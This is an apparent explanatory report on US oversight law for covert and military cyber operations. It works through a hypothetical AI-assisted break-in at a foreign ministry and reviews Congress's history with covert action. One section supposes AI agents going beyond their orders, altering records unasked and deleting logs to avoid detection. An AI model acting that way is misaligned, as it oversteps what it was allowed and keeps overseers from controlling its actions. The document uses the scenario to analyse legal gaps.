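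Under section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a "clandestine" military operation in cyberspace now counts as a traditional military activity. "Clandestine" normally means only that the operation is secret. Section 394 also covers operations where the government intends that they "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is nearly the wording that defines covert action. So the military exception covers the same intended concealment that would make altering the ministry's records a covert action if the CIA did it.

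The president or the Secretary of Defense must authorize the operation. It must also be part of an approved military plan in anticipation of hostilities, defend against attacks on the United States or the Defense Department, support "information related capabilities", or proceed "as directed by the President or the Secretary". Chesney points out that this last option makes the list nearly pointless, because one of those two officials must approve the operation anyway. The authorization does not have to be in writing. Section 394 ties the Secretary's operations to defending the United States and its allies, but an operation responding to an unfriendly government's arms purchase could plausibly meet that condition.

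### What the military owes Congress

Congress replaced the covert-action duties with notices to the defense committees. The U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* requires these committees to be briefed every quarter on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations, including clandestine ones. The Pentagon's policy chief, the commander of Cyber Command and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or their deputies, must give the briefings. They must also provide an unclassified summary memo, according to the legal website PolicyRisk. That memo could become a small public record, although the department can withhold it even though it is unclassified.

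Riskier operations require faster notice. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation." To count as sensitive, an operation must be carried out by the armed forces and intended to achieve a "cyber effect" against a terrorist organization or a country with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities. Officials must also rate it as medium or high risk on at least one measure, such as side effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, though the Secretary can treat an operation as sensitive without such a rating. Covert actions are exempt, since the intelligence committees should already know about them.

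A similar rule covers cyber weapons. Under section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after a cyber tool is used as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law. The committees also receive the combined results of the departments' legal reviews of such tools every quarter.

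Section 130f, in the same title of the U.S. Code, sets the 48-hour deadline for operations outside cyberspace. It applies when the armed forces kill or capture a particular person, fight in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners, or rescue somebody from hostile forces. It covers some drone strikes but would not cover breaking into the ministry. If the stolen mail showed where a militant was hiding and soldiers then captured him, the committees would have to hear about the capture within 48 hours, but they might not hear about the intrusion until the next quarterly briefing.

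One military rule comes closer to requiring advance notice. If the president delegates certain powers over cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary must tell the Armed Services committees within 15 days, according to Chesney. The Secretary must also notify them within 15 days of approving an operational concept under the delegation, and must describe the planned activities, their objectives and the countries where they may occur. The committees may learn that a campaign is coming, but not necessarily when agents will enter a particular ministry.

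The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires presidents to report to Congress when they send forces into hostilities, adds little here. The executive branch interprets "hostilities" narrowly, looking mainly at the danger to American troops. Chesney concludes that under this interpretation, a cyber operation alone would not trigger the resolution.

| | Covert action | Other intelligence activity | Clandestine military cyber operation |
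|---|---|---|---|
| Main statute | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | 50 U.S.C. 3092 | 10 U.S.C. 394 and 395 |
| Approver | The president, in a written finding | Not specified; agency rules decide | The president or the Secretary of Defense, not necessarily in writing |
| Recipient | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Intelligence committees, or by custom the Gang of Four | Defense committees |
| Timing | Before the action, or "in a timely fashion" with reasons | "Currently"; generally within 14 days once the agency decides to report | In the next quarterly briefing, and within 48 hours afterwards if sensitive |
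| Public trace | None required | None required | No public notice required; an unclassified memo goes with the quarterly briefing |

### The ministry under each operator

When its agents copy mail, the CIA must report to the intelligence committees if it considers the operation significant. Before the agents alter the purchase records, the president must sign a finding and report it to those committees or the Gang of Eight. The CIA does not have to tell the defense committees anything at either stage, although the few members who sit on both kinds of committee may know.

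**The NSA** has the same duties while it copies mail. It can't justify altering the records by calling the alteration intelligence collection. If the alteration is a covert action, the president must sign a finding for the NSA too. A long-standing executive order also reserves covert action for the CIA in peacetime unless the president determines that another agency is more likely to succeed, so using the NSA would take a further presidential decision.

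The Secretary of Defense might instead try to treat the alteration as a military operation, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Whether this would work is uncertain. The 1991 compromise requires military personnel under a military commander, and many NSA employees are civilians. Section 394 refers only to "military" operations and does not specify who must carry them out, while section 395 applies only when "the armed forces" carry out the operation. If lawyers accepted an NSA operation under section 394 but decided that the NSA was not part of the armed forces, the operation could require neither a finding nor the 48-hour notice, only the quarterly briefing.

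The simpler course is to hand the access to Cyber Command. The same general would stay in charge, but different congressional committees would be entitled to hear about the next step.

**Cyber Command** could describe the copying as intelligence collection or as preparation for a military operation. Chesney notes that the military has a reason to prefer the military description, since calling it intelligence collection may bring in the intelligence committees. If the copying is described as military preparation, it goes into the quarterly briefing. It probably doesn't require a 48-hour notice, because section 395 covers operations intended to achieve a "cyber effect", a term it doesn't define, and copying mail doesn't change the ministry's data.

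The Secretary of Defense can approve the agents' next step, altering records, without a finding. The defense committees must receive written notice within 48 hours if officials rate the risk as medium or high, as they probably would for tampering with a foreign government's records. The 48 hours start "following such operation", which is easy to date for a missile strike but much harder when agents change a few records each week for six months. Officials could argue that the operation has not ended yet.

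Two related rules might also apply. The U.S. Code's *Notifications relating to military operations in the information environment* requires the Secretary to inform the chief of mission in a country, usually the American ambassador, before authorizing a military operation in the "information environment" that aims to cause an effect there. If the command used the altered records in a wider campaign to influence a foreign audience, it might also need a plan under the U.S. Code's *Military information support operations in information environment*. The Secretary must notify the defense committees within 48 hours after the military carries out a new plan of this kind.

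### If the agents start altering records on their own

The cases so far assume that somebody decides to move from copying files to altering them. AI agents could make that move without asking. Suppose officials let them edit files and give them a broad goal, such as finding out about the arms purchase and reducing the threat from it. One agent concludes that changing the purchase records would serve the goal, and changes them. Its supervisors find out two days later.

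Some changes would make no legal difference. An agent that deletes a log entry to avoid discovery is probably still collecting intelligence, because it does so to keep its access, but changing the purchase records would be legally different.

For the CIA and the NSA, whether the tampering counts as covert action depends on its purpose. Government lawyers could argue that no official meant to influence anything, so there was no covert action and the agents malfunctioned while collecting intelligence. The agency would then owe the committees a written report under section 3092 if it judged this a significant intelligence failure. But one could also argue that the agency chose the goal and supplied the means, so the tampering was its own activity to influence conditions abroad. On that reading, the agency carried out a covert action without a finding and spent money on it illegally. The president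 could not authorize it afterwards, because a finding cannot cover what has already happened. The 48-hour allowance for emergencies would not help either, because it only delays the written finding for a decision the president has already made.

The statute does not settle which reading is right. The first seems closer to the text, and an embarrassed agency would also prefer it. Officials would have less room to argue if they then left the false records in place because the stalled purchase suited American policy. People would now be choosing to influence events abroad and hide it, and from then on they would need a finding.

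For Cyber Command, the answer depends largely on what the president or the Secretary approved. If the approval covered only copying, the tampering was not an authorized operation, and section 394 does not automatically make it a traditional military activity. Lawyers could still rely on the 1991 meaning of that term if the work was related to anticipated hostilities. Otherwise the command would have the same problem as the CIA. Unlike the covert-action statute, section 394 does not explicitly ban approval after the fact, but its requirement that officials authorize the operation suggests that approval should come first.

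The 48-hour notice requirement might also not apply, because section 395 requires an intended effect and no person intended this one. A cautious Secretary would notify the defense committees anyway, but another could wait for the quarterly briefing and might then have to decide whether an accident belongs in it.

Officials can avoid much of this trouble by approving more in advance. The Secretary could authorize a whole campaign against the ministry, including both copying and altering, and let the agents choose the moment. A president could likewise sign a finding broad enough to cover both. This has some precedent in the covert-action law of the 1970s. Watford notes that Congress and the executive agreed under that law that significant activities needed their own findings, while regular operations could go ahead under a program-wide approval. Broad approval would make the agents' switch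 lawful under these statutes, so long as officials took the required notices seriously. It would also mean that the person who signed had decided only to let software choose whether to tamper.

### Does it matter which committee hears?

Wall argues, in a line quoted by Watford, that "oversight by the armed services committees is still congressional oversight". Wall thinks jurisdiction should depend on who controls and funds an operation. Watford similarly proposes moving oversight of military-led collection to the Armed Services committees.

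In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon labeled secret intelligence collection as "operational preparation of the environment" whenever "a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". The committee said such work carried the same diplomatic risks as other spying but often escaped its scrutiny, while the defense committees could not be expected to oversee intelligence. It repeated the complaint in 2016. Watford doesn't think the Pentagon uses the label to evade oversight, because armies need to study a target before they attack it. That is a fair defense of the officers' motives, but the work can escape the intelligence committees' scrutiny even when officers apply the label sincerely.

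Officials may be treating the military label as a broader exemption from reporting than the law provides. Watford observes that an exception to the covert-action definition does not necessarily remove the separate duty to report intelligence activities, so Cyber Command's copying could in principle be a military activity that must also be reported to the intelligence committees. Officials have not usually read the law that way. *The Bloody Nose* (2019) presents a hypothetical version of this dispute, in which an intelligence committee staff member accuses an agency that supported a military cyber operation of breaking the law by failing to notify the committee.

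By 2020 Chesney was less worried about cyber operations than he had been in 2012 about secret military work in general. He called the legal framework "surprisingly robust" because Congress had built new reporting rules while it removed the old ones. But he saw a drawback in letting the Secretary approve operations alone. A president who must sign a finding has a personal reason to have other departments check the plan, and the State Department may get a chance to object. The Secretary's approval doesn't guarantee that review. Chesney added that judging how well the reporting rules work would take extensive interviews with the people who use them.

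The two routes differ more in when lawmakers are told than in who is told. The covert-action statute normally requires advance notice, which would let lawmakers ask what the agents in the ministry operation may alter and who can stop them. If lawmakers hear 48 hours later, they can only ask what the agents altered, and fast-moving agents could complete most of an operation in that time. Neither route gives lawmakers a veto, and late notice under the covert-action statute can be just as slow.

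The public can usually find out more about military operations than about covert actions. The usual military exception rests on the assumption that the United States will acknowledge the overall operation, and the Pentagon discusses its campaigns at hearings. The press has also reported on some cyber operations, including Cyber Command's disruption of a Russian propaganda organization during the 2018 midterm elections. Covert actions sometimes become public too, as the bin Laden raid did within hours, but the president makes a finding on the assumption that the American role will stay hidden.

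That advantage is weakest for operations like the one against the ministry. Section 394 lets the military keep them unacknowledged, and neither the 48-hour notice nor the quarterly briefing has to be public. If Cyber Command altered the records and nobody leaked it, the public might learn no more than if the CIA had done it, and Congress would probably find out later than it would have from the CIA.

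## Who decides whether an AI-assisted operation is lawful?

In nearly every case, lawyers inside the executive branch decide. If the CIA ran the operation against the foreign ministry, its own lawyers would review the plan first, and lawyers from the White House and other departments would join them once the operation needed a presidential finding. If Cyber Command ran it, military lawyers would do most of the legal review. A judge would probably never review the operation in either case.

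### The CIA's lawyers and the people they consult

The CIA's general counsel, whom the Senate confirms, leads the lawyers who advise the agency's officers. As long as the agents only copy mail, these lawyers would mainly ask whether the agency has authority to collect it and what officers may do with any information about Americans.

Altering the purchase records requires a finding. A draft finding normally goes to a group of senior lawyers under the legal adviser to the National Security Council. The group includes the top lawyers from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The State Department's lawyer might notice a treaty problem that a CIA lawyer had missed. But the group meets by custom, and a White House that wants more secrecy can make it smaller. The journalist Charlie Savage reported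 in 2015 that four lawyers did the legal work for the bin Laden raid in such secrecy that Attorney General Eric Holder was briefed only the day before the raid.

If the lawyers disagree, they can ask the Office of Legal Counsel, a small Justice Department office whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding. An official who follows one of its opinions in good faith is very unlikely to face prosecution, because the same department would have to bring the case. The office can also review military and CIA operations together, as it did in a 2010 opinion on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen and al-Qaeda figure in Yemen. A federal appeals court published a redacted version in 2014, after The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it.

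### Executive Order 12333 and the surveillance court

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, reserves covert action for the CIA in peacetime. It is still the main charter for intelligence work that no statute covers in detail. It allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the agency's head issues and the Attorney General approves.

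If the ministry's mail includes letters from an American exporter, the procedures control how long the CIA may keep them, who may search them and when the agency may pass on the exporter's name. The main published versions date from 2016 for the Defense Department, including the NSA, and 2017 for the CIA. They apply to AI as to any other tool, but they were not written for an agent that reads a whole mailbox in minutes.

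The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges selected by the Chief Justice. The government needs its approval, for example, to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the United States. The court has no jurisdiction over covert action or over most spying on foreigners abroad, so if AI agents break into the ministry's own servers, no judge reviews the break-in. If the ministry keeps its email with an American cloud company, the NSA could instead use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order the company to hand it over, and the court supervises the Section 702 program.

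Under Section 702, judges review the government's rules once a year, including the rules for choosing targets and for searching what it collects. The agencies pick the targets themselves. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because the court approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until that certification expires. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, says it expires on March 17, 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), supporters want to do this through the annual defense act before Democrats,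 who would probably reform the program, take the majority. Congress had not decided by November 18.

The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI counted 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. These figures depend on what counts as a search. The 2018 version of the statute defined a query as the use of "terms" to retrieve communications, which fits an analyst typing in a name. An AI agent that reads the data and reports whatever looks important might describe an American whose name no one entered. Government lawyers would have to decide whether this was a query, and the judges might not consider the question unless those lawyers raised it.

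### Military lawyers and weapons reviews

Cyber Command, like other military commands, has its own legal staff, many of them uniformed lawyers called judge advocates. They check a planned operation against the commander's orders, the rules of engagement and the law of war. The Defense Department's law-of-war program also requires the armed forces to train their people in these rules and report possible violations.

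Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with judge advocates' independent legal advice, but it doesn't guarantee that judge advocates keep their posts. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers to act as "roadblocks".

The military also reviews weapons before anyone uses them. The reviewers ask whether a weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops can direct it at military targets, and whether a specific rule bans it. They consider only the weapon's normal, intended use, and leave the legality of each attack to the lawyers advising the commander. The CIA has published no comparable requirement.

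The military services review some cyber tools in the same way. An Air Force instruction from 2011 required a review for software meant to disrupt or damage an enemy's systems, but exempted software meant solely to gain access and copy data. The ministry agents can both copy data and disrupt or damage systems, so under that test they would seem to need a review even if their first orders were only to copy data. But lawyers might decide that the AI model is ordinary software and that only the program it uses to wipe a server is a weapon. Nobody would then review how the model chooses when to use that program.

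### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy does not apply to the ministry operation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities," unarmed vehicles, and systems that are not weapons. The directive binds every organization within the department, including the NSA, but most of the NSA's known AI work falls under one of these exclusions. It would not bind the CIA even if the CIA flew an armed autonomous drone.

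For a military drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, the review is much more thorough. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Lawyers do a preliminary review before the first approval and a full review before the second. The officials must also verify, among other things, that the weapon has performed adequately in realistic tests and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off. If developers later make substantial changes to its algorithms or intended targets, the process starts again.

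Some weapons do not need the senior approvals. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, and some defensive systems that a person supervises. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need.

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of an operator who sends drones against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks individually. It is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out a series of military actions, only one of which is firing a weapon.

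A Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive's text is looser. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how to approve weapons that pick their own targets. The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. Assigning responsibility this way matches NSPM-11, but it doesn't help the operator's lawyer judge the software.

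NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive by September 3. The Pentagon may have done so, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. The White House also told the Pentagon to review the directive every year.

The Pentagon has also struggled to carry out the existing rules. AI in these weapons must be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in April 2026 that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished. By February, the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

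The public can read most of the general rules, but seldom the legal advice on a particular operation:

| Document | Applies to | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence agencies | Yes |
| Procedures approved by the Attorney General | Each intelligence agency | Mostly, with some parts classified or redacted |
| Advice from agency lawyers and the White House group | One operation or finding | Almost never |
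| Office of Legal Counsel opinions | The executive branch | Some; classified ones rarely, and often years later |
| Surveillance court opinions | The government's surveillance programs | Many important ones, with redactions |
| Directive 3000.09 and the law-of-war directive | The Defense Department | Yes |
| Reviews of particular weapons | One weapon or cyber tool | Rarely |

### Why judges seldom decide

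A person who thinks an agency has acted illegally can sue, but courts usually dismiss such cases without deciding whether the agency broke the law.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners whom the government might be watching. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing to sue because they had not shown that interception was "certainly impending", which was hard to show when the targets were secret. Someone whom an AI system had picked out for surveillance would face the same problem, and would probably not know that a model was involved.

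The government can also keep evidence out of court by invoking the state secrets privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo prisoner wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison was there. The Supreme Court still blocked the request, partly because confirmation from the contractors would amount to confirmation from the CIA. The government could make the same argument about AI company engineers who have worked inside an agency.

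Al-Aulaqi's father sued in 2010 to stop the government from killing his son. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Judge John Bates held that the father had no standing and that the Constitution left the decision to the elected branches. He called it "somewhat unsettling" that no court could review a president's decision to kill an American abroad. A drone strike killed al-Aulaqi in 2011.

Criminal trials are a partial exception, because prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence from Section 702 surveillance. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for a defendant's communications. But the judge refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had acted in good faith. Most intelligence operations never lead to a prosecution, so there is no defendant to challenge them in court.

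### What a lawyer would need to know about the model

Judges rarely correct a mistake, so much depends on whether the first lawyer to review an operation understood the AI system. *The Double Black Box*, an essay for Just Security by the law professor Ashley Deeks, is named for an opaque AI system inside an already secret institution. A lawyer reviewing such a system has to rely heavily on tests and on what engineers report.

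Section 702 allows the government to target only foreigners outside the United States. If a model had chosen all of the 2025 targets and been wrong about 1 percent of them, the NSA would have been watching about 3,500 people whom the law did not allow it to target. A lawyer would want to know how often the model makes this mistake, how often human analysts make it, and whether the errors fall mostly on one group, such as Americans living abroad. A general AI benchmark would not measure any of these.

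**Data.** A lawyer needs to know what data the model was trained on and what data it uses during an operation. If an agency customizes a model using intercepted messages, some may contain information about Americans that the agency must later delete. Removing what the model learned from those messages is much harder than deleting the files. Even a good model can also produce wrong results if its data is outdated. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

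Before approving the ministry operation, a lawyer should find out whether the agents can edit files at all. Telling the agents to copy files without changing them is weaker protection than giving them a tool that cannot write to the ministry's systems. The lawyer also needs to know who can stop the agents, how quickly, and whether there will be a complete log afterwards. A new version of the model could change any of these answers, so the approval should specify the model version.

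Lawyers and judges have already badly misunderstood NSA software much simpler than frontier AI. From 2006 the surveillance court let the agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the condition that it search them only with numbers it reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. An automated system compared new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers, and the government told the court that every number on the list met this standard. In January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers did, according to a declassified order by Judge Reggie Walton. The government later admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

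### How far can internal lawyers restrain an agency?

Who decides what is lawful matters more as agencies gain more freedom to use commercial models. The Pentagon has moved to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under such a contract, government lawyers largely decide the limits.

Internal lawyers have some advantages over other overseers. They have clearances and can change a plan before anyone acts on it. Deeks adds that they can advise early on whether to use a model at all, and on what data. Officials also have a selfish reason to listen, since a lawyer's approval protects them later. The public almost never hears about it when a lawyer stops an operation, so the known cases probably make these lawyers look weaker than they are.

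A president can choose which lawyers' advice to follow. In 2011 President Obama wanted to keep bombing Libya beyond the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without approval from Congress. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's top lawyer thought the law did not allow it. Obama sided with the White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser, who thought it did. Lawyers may not object if they expect to be overruled, or to lose their jobs for objecting.

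Secret legal opinions can also drift from the law, because nobody argues the other side and each opinion becomes a precedent for the next. The best-known examples are the Justice Department's approvals of harsh interrogation and warrantless wiretapping after 2001. Review by a judge does not always prevent this. The surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records for years under a secret reading of a statute. After the program leaked, a federal appeals court heard arguments from both sides and ruled in 2015 that the statute had never authorized the program.

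Defenders of the system can reply that it sometimes corrects itself in secret. Justice Department lawyers later withdrew some of the interrogation opinions. In 2011 Judge Bates, sitting on the surveillance court, ruled that part of the NSA's collection under Section 702 violated the Constitution, and the agency changed its methods. Congress has since required the court to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate.

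Bates could rule only because the NSA had noticed that it was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and the government had told the court. An agency that doesn't test its AI agents closely may miss the problems it should report, and it has no court to report to if the agents are working in a foreign ministry's network.

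## What does the record of covert action show about oversight?

Since 1974, the law has required presidents to tell Congress about covert action. In most known cases where they told Congress late or told it very little, Congress found out from the press, from an outsider or by accident. It then usually tightened the rules, and the next failure took a slightly different form.

Much of the evidence up to 2004 comes from *The Agency and the Hill*, a history by former CIA inspector general Snider that the CIA published in 2008. The book covers only covert actions that were already public.

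### Before 1974

According to a CIA paper on the agency's early decades, small subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees approved its funding, and its directors told senior members about large operations as a courtesy. The members funded the agency generously, and a book review on the CIA website describes a tenfold increase in its funding, to $587 million by 1953. Snider found no record that the agency consulted its subcommittees about the coups in Iran in 1953 or Guatemala in 1954, though their leaders probably heard about them afterwards.

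In the 1960s, lawmakers could know a good deal about covert action and still do little about it. The first documented case of advance notice to Congress is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Five weeks beforehand, CIA director Allen Dulles told a House subcommittee that about a thousand Cuban exiles would land in Cuba. Several members asked how they could defeat an army of 200,000, and Dulles said he expected them to "light the fuse" of an uprising. The invasion went ahead and failed within days. The CIA also ran an irregular army in Laos during the 1960s, and more than 50 senators received some information about the program. Senator Stuart Symington heard about it for years before denouncing it as "a secret war".

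The congressional subcommittees that oversaw the CIA knew almost nothing about its actions in Chile. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the agency to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming Chile's president. The CIA paid for propaganda and political pressure (Track I) and separately tried to arrange a military coup (Track II). Snider found no sign that it told any of the subcommittees about either track. In 1973 Richard Helms, who had led the CIA at the time, denied to senators that the agency had tried to overthrow Chile's government or passed money to Allende's opponents. He later pleaded no contest to charges of failing to testify fully and was fined.

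Congress and the public learned about the operations in stages. In April 1974 William Colby, by then the CIA director, described Track I to a House subcommittee in closed session but told only its chairman about Track II. Representative Michael Harrington read the transcript and described its contents to the press.

### The first findings and the Church Committee

Congress responded in December 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to find that each CIA covert action was important to national security and to give "timely" notice of it to six committees. The amendment did not define "timely" (Cumming 2006, *Covert Action*), and presidents and lawmakers argued about the word for the next 17 years.

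The same month, The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists in the United States. The Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church. It soon turned to assassination because CBS News had reported that President Ford said off the record that the inquiries might uncover CIA assassination plots. The Church Committee found that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, but it could not find a document showing that a president had ordered either man killed. It also counted about 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975. Three-quarters of them had never received any review outside the CIA.

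Senator Church compared the CIA to a "rogue elephant". Otis Pike's House committee, which investigated in parallel, concluded instead that the agency had been "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President". The House committee's view fits Chile better, since Nixon himself ordered the operation there. It also implies that tighter White House control would not have prevented the worst episodes, which is partly why Congress created the House and Senate intelligence committees.

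Hughes-Ryan had its first test in Angola in 1975. President Ford signed a finding in July to support two factions in the civil war, and the CIA briefed the six committees. Senator Dick Clark then traveled to Africa and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of those factions. Colby publicly denied that the United States was supplying weapons directly, but in November he told senators in closed session that it was arming the factions, in some cases through other governments. Within weeks Congress voted to cut off the money, the first time it had ended a covert action that way. The notice requirement worked, but only because Clark had investigated for himself. After a former CIA officer published a book about the operation, the Senate intelligence committee drafted a report accusing the agency of "misinforming and misleading the Congress".

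Most notifications to Congress under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment achieved less. The briefings were oral and often cursory. They usually went to a committee's chairman, its senior minority member and one or two staff, who could not discuss them with anyone else. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee described those briefed as "established eunuchs" in an interview.

In 1980 President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about two operations in Iran until they were over. One rescued six American diplomats who were hiding with Canadian colleagues, and the other was the failed attempt to rescue the hostages at the American embassy. Most committee members accepted the secrecy because lives depended on it, but the Senate chairman, Birch Bayh, suggested that a smaller group be told beforehand in future. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 created that group,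 the Gang of Eight. It also cut the number of committees entitled to hear about covert action from eight to two and required the agencies to report significant activities in advance.

### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

President Reagan's covert program in Nicaragua tested the 1980 act. In 1981 he approved support for the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government, and his administration described the aim as stopping arms shipments to guerrillas in El Salvador. Congress forbade using the money to overthrow the Sandinistas, though many contras plainly wanted to overthrow them.

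The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984) describes how the CIA's Nicaragua program grew. When Senator Patrick Leahy visited Central America in January 1983, he found that the program was already growing beyond what the committee had understood. The committee refused to approve more money until Reagan signed a clearer finding, which he did that September. The committee then believed it was being properly consulted, but within months the CIA was helping to mine Nicaragua's harbors.

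The CIA said it told the House committee about the mining of Nicaragua's harbors on January 31, 1984, and the Senate committee on March 8. According to the Senate committee's vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the March notice was one obscure sentence in a two-hour meeting. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman, missed it. When the mining came up during the Senate's debate over the program, he denied it, and the next day he learned that the president had approved it in writing. Goldwater complained in a letter to CIA director William Casey.

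The Wall Street Journal reported the CIA's role on April 6. Four days later the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. Casey first told his employees that the agency had met every legal requirement, and then apologized to the committee. (One member, Jake Garn, thought that Casey had given adequate notice.)

Under the Casey Accords, which the director and the committee's leaders signed in June 1984, the CIA would provide written details of the planned activities and their risks with each new finding. It would also give advance notice of important new steps within a program the president had already approved. The second provision addressed the actual failure, because the mining had taken place under an existing finding. Yet the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence soon found that notices could still arrive too late, and had to negotiate specific time limits. In October 1984, Congress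 cut off military aid to the contras.

### The Iran arms sales

The administration next evaded the cutoff by using the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's advisory body on foreign policy. The cutoff covered the CIA, the Defense Department and any other body "engaged in intelligence activities". NSC staff had already begun raising money for the contras from foreign governments and private donors, and they went on to organize weapons deliveries. Administration lawyers later argued that the NSC staff was not an intelligence body. The intelligence committees asked repeatedly in 1985 and 1986 whether the government was behind the contras' weapons, and officials said it was not.

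Several CIA officers who briefed the committees on Central America knew enough to doubt those denials. According to Snider, they coped by learning as little as they could about the NSC operation. Some gave Congress answers that a court later found false or misleading.

Meanwhile, the NSC staff was selling weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. In November 1985 an aircraft belonging to a CIA front company carried missiles to Iran. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, heard about the flight afterwards and insisted on a presidential finding. On December 5 Reagan signed one that approved the shipment retroactively and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. On January 17, 1986, he signed another that covered future sales and repeated the order. The second finding stayed secret for ten months. That summer, while Casey was withholding it from Congress, he signed an addition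 to the accords that promised the Senate committee notice of significant transfers of military equipment.

Both operations were exposed in the autumn of 1986. In October, Nicaragua shot down a plane carrying supplies to the contras, and a survivor said he believed he was working for the CIA. In November, a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Justice Department officials then found a memo showing that the NSC staff had spent profits from Iran on the contras. *Iran-Contra Affair*, an encyclopedia entry, says that John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later admitted destroying the retroactive finding. The NSC's Oliver North testified that he and Casey had planned to use the profits to fund a permanent private organization that could run covert actions without Congress. Casey had died by then, and nobody could confirm North's account.

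Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* reports that the committees that investigated Iran-Contra blamed people who had broken the law rather than gaps in the law. The Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* also concludes that senior officials violated laws and executive orders. Few of these officials were punished. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because testimony that Congress had compelled under immunity might have influenced their trials. President George H.W. Bush pardoned Caspar Weinberger, the former defense secretary, before his trial. The Washington Post reported that the independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, then published much of the evidence, which he said showed that top officials had lied about what Reagan knew of the November 1985 arms shipment to Iran.

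Congress did not tighten the law on notice of covert action until 1991. In 1986, the Justice Department claimed that the requirement of "timely" notice left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress. Reagan banned retroactive findings by directive in 1987, but a later president could have revoked the directive. The Senate passed a 48-hour limit on delayed notice in 1988, but the House never voted on it. Bush vetoed a weaker version in 1990, partly because the accompanying report defined "timely" as "within a few days".

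The 1991 law put today's rules on findings into statute. It banned spending on covert action without a finding, so presidents could no longer legally avoid the rules by using the NSC staff. But it still required only "timely" notice to Congress. The accompanying report again said this meant a few days, though Snider notes that presidents could still claim a constitutional power to wait longer. Congress had also given the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989.

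The CIA made one later reform itself. In 1991 the agency learned of allegations that one of its sources in the Guatemalan army had been involved in killing an American, but it did not tell the intelligence committees. They found out in 1995, after the American wife of a missing guerrilla leader came to them with suspicions about the CIA. A White House review board judged the failure inadvertent. The CIA disciplined 12 employees and began to review its operations regularly for problems it should report. It also kept a written record of each notice, so the committees could no longer deny having been told.

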